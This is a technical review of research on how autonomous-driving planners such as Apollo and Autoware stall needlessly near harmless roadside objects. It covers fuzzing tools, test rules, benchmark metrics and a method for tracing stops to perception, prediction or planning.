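Before Apollo changes lane, it checks whether another vehicle is in the way. It ignores a vehicle only if the whole vehicle is more than 2.5 m from the centre of the target lane. If that lane is 3.6 m wide, the 2.5 m limit is 0.7 m past its edge, inside the lane the car is leaving.

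A car following in that lane can therefore count as being in the target lane. If both lanes are *w* wide and the following car is 2.11 m wide and centred, its near side is *w* − 1.055 m from the centre of the target lane. Apollo misclassifies it when

*w* − 1.055 < 2.5, which means *w* < 3.555 m.

In a 3.6 m lane, the following car clears the threshold by only 4.5 cm, so a slight drift to one side is enough to bring it into the zone.

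The following car must also be close. The published code uses a distance of 4 m, while the experiment's description allows up to 8 m. Both distances are hard to reconcile with the planning invariant, which requires a following vehicle to keep a safe distance but does not specify one. Under the common advice to stay two seconds behind, 8 m is enough only up to 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. At higher speeds the following driver is tailgating, which conflicts with the assumption that the attacker's objects obey driving norms.

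Apollo's behavior is wrong at any speed, because a tailgater in the car's own lane does not occupy the next one. But the fault should occur less often in free-flowing traffic than the lane widths suggest, and more often in slow, dense traffic.

The other two faults in this group occur when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car must use the oncoming lane to pass it. Apollo first checks whether the vehicle is waiting in a queue, which the car shouldn't overtake. It looks for another object a short distance in front of the vehicle that overlaps with it sideways. If it finds one, Apollo waits, on the assumption that the vehicle will move once the way ahead clears.

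The rule doesn't check whether the object in front can move, so it treats a lorry unloading behind a parked car or a box as part of a traffic jam. In the conference version of their study, Wan and colleagues describe this as misjudging whether the car needs to borrow the lane.

A single decision to wait might well be correct, because a human driver may also mistake the lorry for part of a queue and wait a few seconds before realising that nothing is moving. Apollo's error is that it never revises its conclusion, and a single PlanFuzz run cannot show this.

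The last fault is the only one that is probably a coding mistake. Before borrowing a lane, Apollo estimates how much of its view each object blocks. It sweeps an imaginary beam across the 180 degrees in front of the car, from right to left. The object's right edge is where the beam first hits it, and the left edge is where the beam next misses. If the angle between the edges exceeds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), Apollo treats its view as too blocked to proceed.

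A marker in the program records that the beam has found a right edge, but the code never resets this marker before it examines the next object. Suppose the first object lies between 12 and 6 degrees to the right of straight ahead. It blocks 6 degrees, which is acceptable. When the sweep for the second object begins at 90 degrees to the right, the beam misses. Because the marker is still set, the program records this direction as the left edge. It then compares it with the right edge of the first object:

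90 − 12 = 78 degrees

The result is far above the limit, even though neither object blocks much of the view. Almost any second object has this effect, wherever it stands, so PlanFuzz found the fault in one second on average and random sampling was just as fast.

### Causes of the nine faults

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the faults to overly cautious settings or logic. Three come from safety margins, two around stationary objects and one around moving vehicles. The other five come from misjudging what vehicles, pedestrians or parked bicycles will do. The researchers classify the ninth fault as a likely coding mistake because a comment by Apollo's developers describes a separate calculation for each object, which the program does not perform.

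A reviewer could notice the missing reset by comparing the view calculation with its comment. The other eight routines seem to do what their developers intended, so to find their faults a reviewer would have to ask whether the intended behavior was right.

Margins and misjudged intentions overlap more than the classification suggests. Apollo infers that a bicycle is waiting if it is within 5 m of a lane, and that a car occupies the target lane if part of it is within 2.5 m of the centre. Six of the nine faults come from a sideways distance that is too large: the three safety margins, the standing pedestrian, the bicycles and the following car. The planners use nearness to judge other facts, such as whether an object blocks the lane or is waiting to move. With a larger distance, a planner is less likely to miss a real hazard but takes more harmless objects into account, so simply reducing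 these numbers could create new dangers.

### Runs with the complete software

The planner tests used true object positions, so Wan and colleagues also tested three of the faults in a simulator with the complete driving software, including localisation, perception and control. These faults involved Autoware's margin around stationary objects, Apollo's stop-sign list and Apollo's lane-change check. The team repeated the simulations more than ten times.

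In the Autoware simulation, the car began to brake as soon as it detected two cardboard boxes beside the lane and stopped about 10 m before them. It was still there about 30 minutes later. Waiting could not prove that the stop was permanent, so Wan and colleagues also examined the code and confirmed that nothing in it would make the car move again.

In the stop-sign simulation, Apollo crossed the empty junction normally when no bicycles were nearby, but it stayed at the stop line when two bicycles were parked beside the road.

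In both versions of the lane-change simulation, the car running Apollo had to move left before a junction while another car followed it. When the following car drove slightly to the right within its lane, Apollo changed lanes. When the following car drove slightly to the left, Apollo stayed in its lane and missed the turn, although the target lane was empty. The following car's presence alone therefore cannot explain the missed turn.

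Apollo can plan a new route after missing a turn, so one failure may delay the passenger by only a few minutes. Wan and colleagues point out that the car might never arrive if the same failure happened on every new route, but they did not simulate this worst case.

Wan and colleagues do not report how many of the repeated runs ended in a stop or a missed lane change, so it is uncertain how reliably the three faults occur. The evidence for the other six consists of the planner tests and the code. In slides for a talk on the study, Wan and colleagues caution that a result from testing one module is not the same as a real-world vulnerability.

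### The recording from a real car

Wan and colleagues also tested the Autoware fault with data from a real car. They marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. A person drove a Lincoln MKZ with a roof-mounted lidar along the lane while the sensors recorded. The researchers then ran Autoware's object detection and planner on the recording. In every frame, the software detected both objects correctly and the planner chose to stop.

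This result is consistent with the calculation that two margins of 1.2 m leave 1.1 m of a 3.5 m lane, about half the width the car needs. It also shows something the simulations did not, which is that real lidar data and Autoware's own detection software produced an object list that triggered the fault.

The planner was not controlling the car in the recording, so the recording can't show how hard the car would have braked, where it would have stopped or whether it would have stayed stopped. The simulation covers those questions, but it used artificial sensor data instead of data from real sensors.

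Wan and colleagues do not report a comparison recording of the same lane without the box and the bin, which would have helped rule out something else in the car park as the reason the planner stopped. The agreement with the code makes another cause unlikely, but a comparison would have been easy to add. The experiment tested only Autoware, so none of the seven Apollo faults has similar support.

A person drove the only real car in the experiment, and the bicycle result came from simulation. A press statement from the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2022), made the experiment sound more conclusive than it was. It said the team had set up a course on the UCLA campus to test how driverless cars react to ordinary roadside objects, and had found that boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones could make them stop abruptly.

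### How far the results apply

Apollo's lane check fails only on narrow streets, but the lane-change check and Autoware's margin around stationary objects also cause faults on roads of ordinary width. The stop-sign fault doesn't depend on lane width.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem is not limited to one program. Autoware's planner is a single state machine, which switches between a fixed set of driving states, while Apollo divides decisions into separate tasks and selects them according to the scenario. Yet both stop for objects beside a clear lane. The seven Apollo faults also occur in two versions whose planners differ considerably. Still, three planners from two projects are a small sample, and the two Apollo versions are not independent.

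Baidu's *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, a Chinese-language guide to Apollo's planning code, acknowledges that the scenario-based design may miss unusual scenes and suggests adding scenarios to cover them. Adding scenarios would not have prevented the stop-sign fault, because Apollo already had a scenario for stop signs and the error was in the rule inside it.

Code from the open-source Apollo project has controlled real cars. According to *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), Baidu had used the planner on dozens of its own vehicles since Apollo 1.5 and had driven about 68,000 km with it by May 2018. These were early test vehicles, so this doesn't establish that Baidu's later commercial robotaxis used the routines in which PlanFuzz found faults. There is even less evidence about other companies, since Wan and colleagues had no access to their code.

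People also encounter unexplained stops in this software without an attacker. In *Autoware ego vehicle stop in the middle of a route*, a user of Autoware 1.13 describes a car, simulated or real, that sometimes stopped partway through its route after meeting a moving vehicle. The planner was from the same family as the one Wan and colleagues tested, but its state at the time was "End". It may have wrongly registered the trip as finished, so this could be a different fault.

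Wan and colleagues confirmed that all seven Apollo faults were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time, which had made only minor changes to the planner. *SafePlanner* (2026), a more recent test of Apollo's planner, searches for hazardous driving but does not establish whether the older faults remain.

A patent document from Baidu (2022) describes choosing the margin for passing an obstacle based on the lane and the car's speed and width, instead of using a fixed value. The document appeared in February 2022, two months before Wan and colleagues presented their study, so it is not evidence that Baidu was responding to their findings. It also does not show that any Apollo release works this way.

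It is also unclear whether Autoware's current planner still keeps an excessive margin from roadside objects. ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, describes a newer path-planning package that handles the left and right limits of a path in detail, which suggests that the code has changed.

Wan and colleagues informed 24 companies that develop self-driving vehicles, according to their slides, which record no reply from the developers of Apollo or Autoware. In a later talk, *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*, co-author Chen (2023) said that disclosures had prompted more than 30 companies to begin investigations. That figure covers several years of his group's work on sensors, perception and planning, so it's unclear how many of those companies investigated these nine faults or changed anything as a result.

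Both projects publish their code, so an assessor can resolve some of this uncertainty by running the nine scenes on current releases. Searching the code for the old thresholds would be quicker but less reliable, because developers may have kept a 5 m threshold and added a check for a rider, or removed the number and kept the mistaken inference in another form.

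## Testing complete driving systems for stalls

PlanFuzz feeds objects directly to the planner and reads its decision. Many testers can't do this because they have a finished driving system, often running in a simulator, and can observe only how the car moves. They have to base their test rules on that movement, which makes it harder to tell a stall from a justified wait.

### Timing how long the car stands still

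The simplest rule is a timer that reports a fault when the car stays still longer than a set limit. The tool in *SafePlanner* uses one to test Apollo 7.0. The tool also reports a fault if the car hits something or fails its mission, for example by arriving too late or ignoring an order to pull over.

Apollo's planner classifies each moment of driving as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and runs different code for each. The researchers read the source code to find the 80 possible transitions between scenes, and tested 30 of them. They combined these 30 transitions with 32 ways one other vehicle might behave near the car, such as cutting in or braking ahead. This gave 712 starting scenarios. Fuzzing then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre to produce 20,635 test cases.

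The tool flagged 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 root causes. Five causes, covering 156 cases, led only to immobility. Another three, covering 179 cases, led to immobility in some cases and to collisions or failed missions in others. Only 22 cases came from causes that always led to a collision. Apollo got stuck more often than it crashed, however the mixed cases are divided. These counts depend on what the fuzzer tested, so they don't predict how often either would happen on a road.

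One of the stalls, with 48 cases, is a deadlock at a stop sign. Apollo makes the car stop at a line by placing a virtual wall there, which the planner treats as an obstacle. Once the car has stopped and may go, the planner ignores the wall. The deadlock develops as follows:

1. The car needs to change lane and then turn right at a junction with a stop sign, but the lane change fails.
2. Apollo calculates a new route and clears the planner's history.
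3. The planner classifies the scene again. It recognises a stop-sign scene from the position of the car's front end relative to the sign. The front has already crossed the stop line, so the planner chooses ordinary lane following.
4. The wall is still in place, and only the code for stop-sign scenes can remove it. The car never moves again.

PlanFuzz would have had little chance of finding this fault, because it tests single decisions and the deadlock builds up over many.

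Another stall, with 50 cases, comes from a check on whether two lanes are neighbours. The car started in lane 4 of a road and had to reach lane 1 by way of lanes 3 and 2. Apollo allows a move between two lanes only if the distance *d* between their centre lines satisfies

*d* < *w*₁/2 + *w*₂/2 + 0.3 m,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the widths of the lanes. Both lanes were 3.5 m wide, so the limit was 3.8 m. The measured distance was 3.88 m. Because of those 8 cm, Apollo produced no path into lane 3, and it gave no warning that it couldn't make the lane change.

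The centres of two adjoining 3.5 m lanes should be 3.5 m apart, so the map contained either a 38 cm gap or an error of that size. Apollo's 30 cm allowance was slightly too small to cover it. Both stalls disappeared when the researchers patched the code, which supports their explanations.

An attacker could not cause the lane-link stall by adding objects, because that stall depends only on the map. It is less clear whether an attacker could cause the stop-sign deadlock. The deadlock starts with a failed lane change, and Wan and colleagues had shown that a following car could cause such a failure in earlier versions of Apollo. *SafePlanner* does not test whether a following car can cause the deadlock this way.

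The timer can also detect stalls that a planning invariant excludes. Apollo forbids all lane changes near junctions, so if a vehicle stops in front of the car there, the car stays behind it. According to Apollo's documentation, the system should find another route after a long wait, but the researchers found that the software lacks this function. A planning invariant would not apply because a stationary object is in the lane.

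Whether a wait counts as a fault depends on the time limit. Waiting behind a van is normal for 30 seconds but not for 20 minutes. *SafePlanner* does not state its limit, so readers can't judge how many of the flagged waits a human driver would also have accepted. A generous limit would remove most false alarms from traffic lights and queues, and it would add little testing time, because only runs in which the car is already stationary would take longer.

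The search favours scenarios in which the car comes close to the other vehicle, drifts from the centre of its lane or points away from the lane's direction. It was not designed to find stalls, and its score does not reward standing still. The scenarios also contain no pedestrians, bicycles or roadside objects, so of the seven faults PlanFuzz found in Apollo, only the one involving a following car could have occurred.

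### Scoring a drive against traffic law

A timer treats every long stop alike, whereas a formula based on traffic law can specify when a car has to move. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such formulas to test how Apollo 7.0 reacts to ordinary street furniture. Their tool, TrashFuzz, adds bins, benches, trees and similar objects to a simulated roadside and searches for arrangements that lead Apollo to break the law.

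The objects have to look normal, so the researchers wrote 12 placement rules based on published guidance from Singapore's transport and parks authorities and from waste companies. For example, a bin must stay off the road and stand at least 0.5 m from other objects, and a tree must be at least 3 m from a lamp post. TrashFuzz discards any change that breaks a rule. When the researchers placed seven objects at random, only 1.6% of the scenes met all the rules.

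To guide the search, TrashFuzz calculates how close each drive came to breaking a law. Suppose the law is that the car must always stay below 100 km/h. The formula is

□(*speed* < 100),

where the box means "at every moment". The score is the smallest value that 100 − *speed* takes during the drive. If the car's top speed was 90 km/h, the score is 10. A score of zero or less means that the car broke the law.

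A formula can test for stalls by requiring the car to move within a set time. Suppose the car must exceed 1 km/h at some moment in the 20 seconds after a light turns green. The score is the largest value of *speed* − 1 during that period, so a car that never moves scores −1 and fails.

TrashFuzz changes one object at a time, runs the simulation again and builds on the change that affected the score most. Sun and colleagues used it to make Apollo break 15 of the 24 laws they could test. In most cases Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed, though Sun and colleagues do not give a count. In others it drove too aggressively, and in one of these it treated a red light as green.

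A law can often be broken in several ways, so the researchers also divided the 24 laws into 82 "violation goals", each describing one way to break a law. The table shows how many of these goals Apollo reached on average over four rounds.

| Objects added | Violation goals covered (of 82) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 13.25 |
| 3 | 15.75 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 7 | 19.75 |

Almost half of the increase comes with the first object, but part of that jump may be due to extra runs rather than the object. TrashFuzz could use up to 620 runs to find violations once it had an object to move, while Sun and colleagues report no search for the street without added objects and do not say how often they ran it. Simulated drives vary, so 620 drives along the unaltered street might also have covered more than seven goals. The steady rise from one object to seven is better evidence that the objects matter, because the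 limit on runs was the same throughout.

The search method seems to matter less than the objects. When the researchers gave an older genetic algorithm the same objects, placement rules and number of runs, it covered 18.25 goals with seven objects.

Traffic laws written as formulas give an assessor a standard that the developer did not write. Whether the standard is suitable depends on the laws chosen, and this test combined placement rules from Singapore with traffic laws from China. The formulas will also miss some needless waits, since a car that waits at an empty junction may not be breaking any law. When a car does break a law, the assessor can't tell from the violation alone which part of the software is at fault. Sun and colleagues attribute the violations to perception, as when Apollo mistakes a bin for a pedestrian and waits for it.

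TrashFuzz doesn't need source code, but it reads the perception software's output and data from the vehicle, which an assessor could get from a cooperative company but a passer-by could not. An attacker could move a bin but not a mature tree, so a tester studying attacks should separate the results for movable objects from the rest.

### Comparing routes before and after a harmless change

Tests of Apollo reached seven violation goals with no objects added, so a violation on a street with added objects may have another cause. A tester can check by running the same trip with and without the objects. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) bases a test rule on this comparison.

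Researchers used a tool called Decictor to test Apollo 7.0 on six trips, including a left turn, a U-turn and a stretch of lane following. They first checked by hand that Apollo took the best route on each trip. Decictor adds traffic cones or other vehicles that should not affect that route. For each two-second step of the trip, it calculates the area the car will cover and keeps the new objects out of that area. When the researchers replayed the original route in the altered scenes, the car could still complete it in 97.9% of the scenes.

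Small differences between two drives are normal, so Decictor divides the map into 2 m squares and compares the squares that the car crossed. If *A* is the set of squares on the original route and *B* the set on the new one, the similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of squares on both routes divided by the number on either. Decictor flags the new route if the similarity is 0.6 or less.

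Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original route crosses 50 squares. A new route of 50 squares that shares 45 with the original has a similarity of 45/55, or 0.82, and passes. A detour of 60 squares that shares only 30 has a similarity of 30/80, or 0.38, so Decictor flags it.

This rule cannot detect stops because the squares record where the car went but not when. A car that waits five minutes beside a cone and then continues along the original route still has a similarity of 1. Decictor also discards every run in which the car fails to complete its trip, because other tools can detect those with a time limit. It does catch a car that gives up a turn or lane change and keeps driving, which an immobility timer would miss.

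Decictor ran for four hours per trip and flagged an average of 63.9 scenes across the six trips. Random placement of objects under the same restrictions, the best of nine other methods, flagged 35.4. The researchers then kept only the scenes in which every co-author agreed that the new route was worse, which left 38.7 for Decictor and 20.9 for random placement.

About 39% of Decictor's alarms therefore failed the review. The original route was still drivable in nearly all the altered scenes, so in most of the rejected cases the new route was probably about as good as the original. The co-authors confirmed every alarm in lane following, but only 1.1 of 5.8 on another trip. Some of the rejected alarms may still be real faults, because one dissenting co-author was enough to exclude a scene.

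Cheng and colleagues attribute 57% of the flagged decisions to Apollo misjudging how obstacles affect a lane or how much space is between them. Another 12% come from excessive caution about vehicles behind the car. These causes resemble faults that PlanFuzz found in versions 3.0 and 5.0, which suggests that similar overcaution remained in version 7.0, although not necessarily in the same lines of code. Decictor also uses true object positions, so perception errors can't explain these decisions.

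In one example, two obstacles near the exit of a junction led Apollo to treat a 3.5 m lane as impassable for a car 2.1 m wide. The lane check from version 5.0 probably does not explain this. Cheng and colleagues describe harmless changes as ones that leave more than 0.5 m between the car and each obstacle. For a car in the middle of the lane, the obstacles could then reach less than 0.2 m into it from each side. With the old margins of 0.4 m, the check would find more than

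3.5 − (2 × 0.2) − (2 × 0.4) = 2.3 m,

which is enough for the car. Either the margin was larger in this case or a different rule rejected the lane.

### Stalls in learned driving systems

The rules described so far need only the car's movements and surroundings, so testers can also apply them to neural networks. Learned systems can get stuck for a reason that doesn't apply to hand-written planners.

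Many of these systems learn by imitating recorded driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) measured how often such a system stopped and never moved again, which researchers call the inertia problem. The problem became more prominent with more training data. According to *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a system that stops at a traffic light, for example, often stays there.

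*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces the problem to a misleading correlation in the training data between low speed and no acceleration. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light, with ten decisions recorded per second. Of the 300 decisions made at zero speed, 299 are to stay and one is to go. A network that learns "if stationary, stay stationary" gets 99.7% of them right without using the color of the light.

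A car may fail to set off again after a stop, even if its safety margins aren't too large and the stop itself was correct. To detect this fault, a tester has to remove the reason for stopping and check whether the car moves again, as the European Commission's test for automated valet parking does with an obstacle in the car's path. An attacker would need to cause only a brief stop to stall a car with this fault. None of the three studies tests this possibility, and all of them examine research models, so they don't show how common the problem is in commercial fleets.

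Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *SimADFuzz*, applied an immobility timer to InterFuser, a learned system that had come second in a public driving competition. Their fuzzer varied the weather and the routes of vehicles and pedestrians. In six hours it found 35 violations: 11 stuck cars, 20 lane violations and four collisions.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that congestion can also trigger the timer. Congestion is unlikely to explain many of the 11 cases, because each scene contained only three vehicles, including the one under test. But they describe only two kinds of stuck car, and neither is a clear example of semantic denial of service. In one, a pedestrian stood in InterFuser's way for a long time, and InterFuser waited instead of changing lanes. A human driver would also have stopped, at least at first. In the other, InterFuser misjudged a traffic light and stayed on a ramp, which is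 a perception error.

The count of 11 is also a poor measure of how many faults there are. The researchers counted two violations as different if they occurred at different times or places, so one fault could appear several times. InterFuser's settings were cautious, with a speed limit of 5 m/s and a low threshold for deciding that a light was red.

#### Testing whether the car takes a safe gap

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that a car can pass a safety test by not moving. They tested four modular systems, including Apollo and Autoware, and four learned ones, and calculated when each car could have gone safely.

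Consider a car that has to merge onto a main road. If it accelerates, it needs a time *T* to reach the merge point. Another vehicle approaches on the main road at the speed limit *v* and is a distance *x* from the same point. The car can get there first if

*x* ≥ *T* × *v*.

A car waiting to merge needs enough time before the next approaching vehicle arrives, and enough room beyond the merge point to brake behind any vehicle in front. With invented values of 4 seconds for that time and 15 m/s for the other vehicle's speed, the approaching vehicle must be at least 60 m away. If it is much further away and the road ahead is free, a car that keeps waiting is too cautious.

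Apollo waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merging tests at a yield sign, a fault none of the other seven systems showed. Autoware and two learned systems, MILE and Transfuser, did not complete a lane change from any of the tested starting states, however much room they had. The formula leaves no margin for comfort, so a careful driver might also wait just above the threshold, but that does not explain why these three systems never changed lane.

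In another test by Li and colleagues, a learned system called LMDrive merged in front of a vehicle 35 m from the merge point. When they added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 m from the merge point, LMDrive waited for the traffic to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference if there was room to merge ahead of the first. This is close to semantic denial of service, because an ordinary car in an ordinary position changed the decision. However, it is a single example, and Li and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

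#### Testing where the car stops trying

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested six learned systems and one rule-based system in the CARLA simulator. In one set of scenes, two cars are parked on opposite sides of the road, and the gap between them shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 m to zero. The test car is 1.84 m wide. The researchers label a gap passable if it is at least 2.30 m wide, which allows for mirrors and some clearance. Apollo 5.0's lane check would require 2.64 m for a car of the same width.

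For each gap width, researchers measure how often the car attempts the gap and how often it gets through without contact. If the car doesn't attempt a passable gap, its stop is unjustified. These tests cover scenes that planning invariants leave out, where objects reach into the road but leave enough room to pass.

The label "blocked" is partly a convention. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduced a learned planner that takes a list of objects as input. In three runs, this planner drove through a 2.07 m gap without contact even though the label was "blocked". A tester could also apply planning invariants directly to this planner, because adding, moving or removing an object only requires editing the list.

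In this test, some learned systems were not cautious enough. Two of the six never stopped at a blocked gap and touched the parked cars in all 12 runs. Bulat and colleagues penalise both too much and too little caution by averaging the rate of clean passes through passable gaps and the rate of stops at blocked ones, so a car that never moves scores 0.5. Across several types of scene, including turns through oncoming traffic, the rule-based system scored 0.74 and TFv6, the best learned system, scored 0.60.

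#### Why benchmark scores can hide stalls

Published benchmark results can hide stalls, so an assessor may need to run new tests. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short routes in CARLA, includes a comfort score based on checking each one-second segment of a drive for harsh movements. A stationary car passes every check. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between this score and the time that eight systems spent standing still, so the systems that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Measuring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

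The main driving score can hide slow driving too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two ways of calculating it. One multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving penalty, so a car that completes its route with three such penalties and no other faults scores 34 out of 100. The other moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure and relaxes the time limit, so the same drive scores 100. An assessor using these scores should ask which method produced them and how long the car was stationary on each route.

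### Choosing and combining test rules

The rules produce different false alarms and miss different faults. All of them can work without source code, but checking a planning invariant requires access to the planner's inputs and decisions.

| Test rule | Likely false alarms | Likely misses | Could an attacker cause the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning invariant | Justified caution, such as stopping for a child at the kerb | Scenes with any object in the road | Yes, because the objects are ones an attacker could add |
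| Immobility timer | Queues and long red lights | Missed turns and stops shorter than the limit | Unknown until the tester finds the cause |
| Traffic-law formula | Violations that the added objects did not cause | Needless waits that break no law | Sometimes: bins can be moved, but trees cannot |
| Route comparison | New routes that are just as good | Stops, both temporary and permanent | Often, because the changes are cones and other vehicles |
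| Calculated or measured gap | Reasonable caution near the threshold | Situations that the tester did not model | Often, because other vehicles form the gap |

A tester without access to the planner can make up for many of these weaknesses by combining rules. The tester runs each trip with and without the added objects, and applies both a timer and a route comparison. If the car stalls or takes a detour only when the objects are present, they are the likely cause. To exclude cases in which the objects really were in the way, the tester then checks whether their positions meet the conditions of a planning invariant, or measures the gap if they reach into the road.

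Each version of the trip needs several runs, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. A run in Cheng and colleagues' experiment took about 67 seconds of simulation, so five runs with the objects and five without would take around 11 minutes. Testing every scene a fuzzer generates this way would be too slow, but it is practical for the few hundred that a timer or route comparison has already flagged.

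## Telling planner faults from phantom obstacles and misread scenes

A tester who finds that a car stalls only when certain objects are present still doesn't know which part of the software mishandled them. Perception may have reported something that wasn't there, prediction may have expected a parked car to pull out, or the planner may have stopped despite having an accurate picture of the scene. The fix depends on which part failed. Reducing the safety margin won't stop a car from braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a better object detector won't help if the planner rejects an empty lane as too narrow.

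### Correcting one input at a time

A tester can find the source by replaying the scene and correcting the planner's inputs. Wan and colleagues used true object positions from the start, but a tester who starts from a halt of the complete system can get there in stages:

1. Replay the recorded object list and forecasts, and confirm that the planner stops again.
2. Replace the object list with the true types, sizes, positions and speeds, and let the prediction software make new forecasts from them.
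3. Replace the forecasts as well, using the paths that the objects really took.

If the stop disappears at step 2, the error came from perception. If it disappears at step 3, the error came from prediction. If the stop remains after both steps, the planner is the most likely cause.

A stop can have two causes, however, and these steps may reveal only one of them. It is therefore worth adding a replay with the recorded object list and true forecasts. (A phantom obstacle has no true path, so the tester can let it stand still.) The results then form a pattern:

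| True objects only | True forecasts only | Both | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | stop | go | Perception |
| stop | go | go | Prediction |
| go | go | go | A perception error that prediction made worse |
| stop | stop | go | Separate errors in perception and prediction |
| stop | stop | stop | The planner, or an input that nobody corrected |

The last row needs a further check because the planner also relies on a map, traffic signals, road signs and the car's estimate of its own position, and an error in any of these would remain in every replay. The stop may also be correct. A planning invariant or a measured gap can show whether the planner should have kept going.

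True object positions are easy to obtain in a simulator. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared them with the objects Apollo 7.0 reported, ten times a second. Their tool pairs each reported object with a real one of the same category so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. It then calculates

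precision = reported objects with a real counterpart / all reported objects.

If Apollo reports four objects and three match the ground truth, precision is 75%, and the fourth may be a phantom or a real object in the wrong category. Apollo sometimes mistakes a bin for a pedestrian, which this method would count as one phantom pedestrian and one missed bin. For a road recording, somebody has to measure or label the true positions by hand.

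The replay has to start with the planner's memory restored, as in PlanFuzz. Otherwise, stops that depend on earlier decisions, such as the stop-sign deadlock in *SafePlanner*, could disappear only because that memory is missing.

True forecasts also give the planner information no driver could have had. In the example of the man on the pavement with his phone, the prediction software reasonably gave a small chance that he would step out. In the replay he is certain to stay where he is, so the car drives on, and the table classes the original stop as a prediction fault even though the planner overreacted to a small risk. A fairer test gives the planner several forecasts, with chances of, say, 1%, 5% and 20% that he steps out, and records the lowest chance at which it stops. If it stops at 1%, the planner is too cautious. If it stops only at 20% and the prediction software gave 20%, the forecast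 is the problem.

Recorded paths can also mislead because people react to the car. Someone who crossed after the car stopped might have waited if it had kept moving.

### One stop worked through

Suppose a car with Apollo 5.0's lane check stops on a single-lane street 3.0 m wide. A cardboard box stands just outside each edge of the lane, and a woman is waiting on the pavement a little further on. The log shows that perception placed the left-hand box 15 cm inside the lane and that the predicted path for the woman led into the road, though she never stepped into it. This example is invented, but it uses Apollo's actual margin of 0.4 m and car width of 2.11 m.

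With the recorded positions, the lane check finds

3.0 − 0.15 − (2 × 0.4) = 2.05 m,

which is too narrow. With the true positions it finds 2.20 m, which is just enough.

| Objects | Forecasts | Space in the lane | Woman's expected path | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 2.05 m | into the road | stop |
| True | Recalculated | 2.20 m | into the road | stop |
| Recorded | True | 2.05 m | stays on the pavement | stop |
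| True | True | 2.20 m | stays on the pavement | go |

Perception and prediction each had an error that was enough on its own to stop the car. A tester who used only the three basic steps would have found that the car no longer stopped in the last step, and would have blamed prediction alone. The developer would then have fixed the prediction error, but the car would still have stopped at the boxes.

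On a 2.7 m street, the lane check fails even with true positions, so the car stops in every replay. This suggests that the fault is in the planner.

The procedure shows where an error entered, which isn't always the best place to fix it. On the 3.0 m street, a 15 cm detection error mattered because the lane check had only 9 cm to spare. With margins of 0.3 m, the same error would have left 2.25 m of width, and the boxes would not have stopped the car. A developer could reasonably improve the detector, the margin or both.

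Wan and colleagues' car-park recording comes closer than any other published case to a full diagnosis using data from a real car. The system detected both objects correctly and neither moved, so correcting the planner's inputs would have changed very little, which leaves the planner itself as the remaining explanation.

An outsider usually has much less evidence. Wan and colleagues discuss a video of a Waymo car held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking the road. They suspect the planner because the screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but acknowledge that there is no official explanation. The screen is useful evidence against a phantom obstacle but weaker evidence about prediction, since a passenger display need not show every forecast the planner received.

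### How a phantom becomes a brake command

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) details how Apollo 3.0 gets from laser light to a decision to stop. The lidar produces a cloud of points, each marking a place where a laser pulse seems to have bounced off something. Apollo discards points that lie off the mapped road and sorts the rest into a grid of cells seen from above. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to be part of an obstacle.

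Apollo groups cells that score above 0.5 and keeps a group if its average confidence is above 0.1. It draws a box around each group it keeps and tracks it over time. It then passes the box to prediction and planning, as it would for a real object.

A group with a confidence of 0.11 therefore becomes an object, while one with 0.09 is discarded. Cao and colleagues mention positions, shapes and types among the information that planning uses, but not confidence scores. If the planner doesn't receive the score, it cannot distinguish a doubtful object from a certain one.

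False lidar points do not always make a car's software perceive an obstacle. When Cao and colleagues reproduced earlier laser attacks on a lidar, Apollo's detection software did not register an obstacle from any of the patterns they tried. They succeeded only after using full knowledge of that software to calculate where to place the false points. They tested the calculated points on 300 moments from a 30-second recording of real driving in Sunnyvale, California, and Apollo perceived an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75% of them. It classified every successful phantom as a vehicle.

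Cao and colleagues then fed altered recordings to Apollo to test its planner. In one, the car was moving at 43 km/h when the phantom appeared, and the planned speed fell to zero within a second. That is a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can usually provide on a dry road. The simulator moved the car exactly as planned, without modelling vehicle physics. The result therefore shows that the planner commanded braking as hard as possible, but a real car would have taken longer to stop.

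In the other recording, the car was waiting at a red light when a phantom appeared in front of it, and it didn't move when the light turned green. Apollo can drive round stationary objects, but by default it needs at least 15 m to do so, and this one was much closer. The halt lasts only as long as the false points do and disappears with true positions, so its source is perception rather than a planner fault of the kind that PlanFuzz looks for. The 15 m rule is still a limitation in the planner, because it would also keep Apollo from driving round a real broken-down car a few metres ahead.

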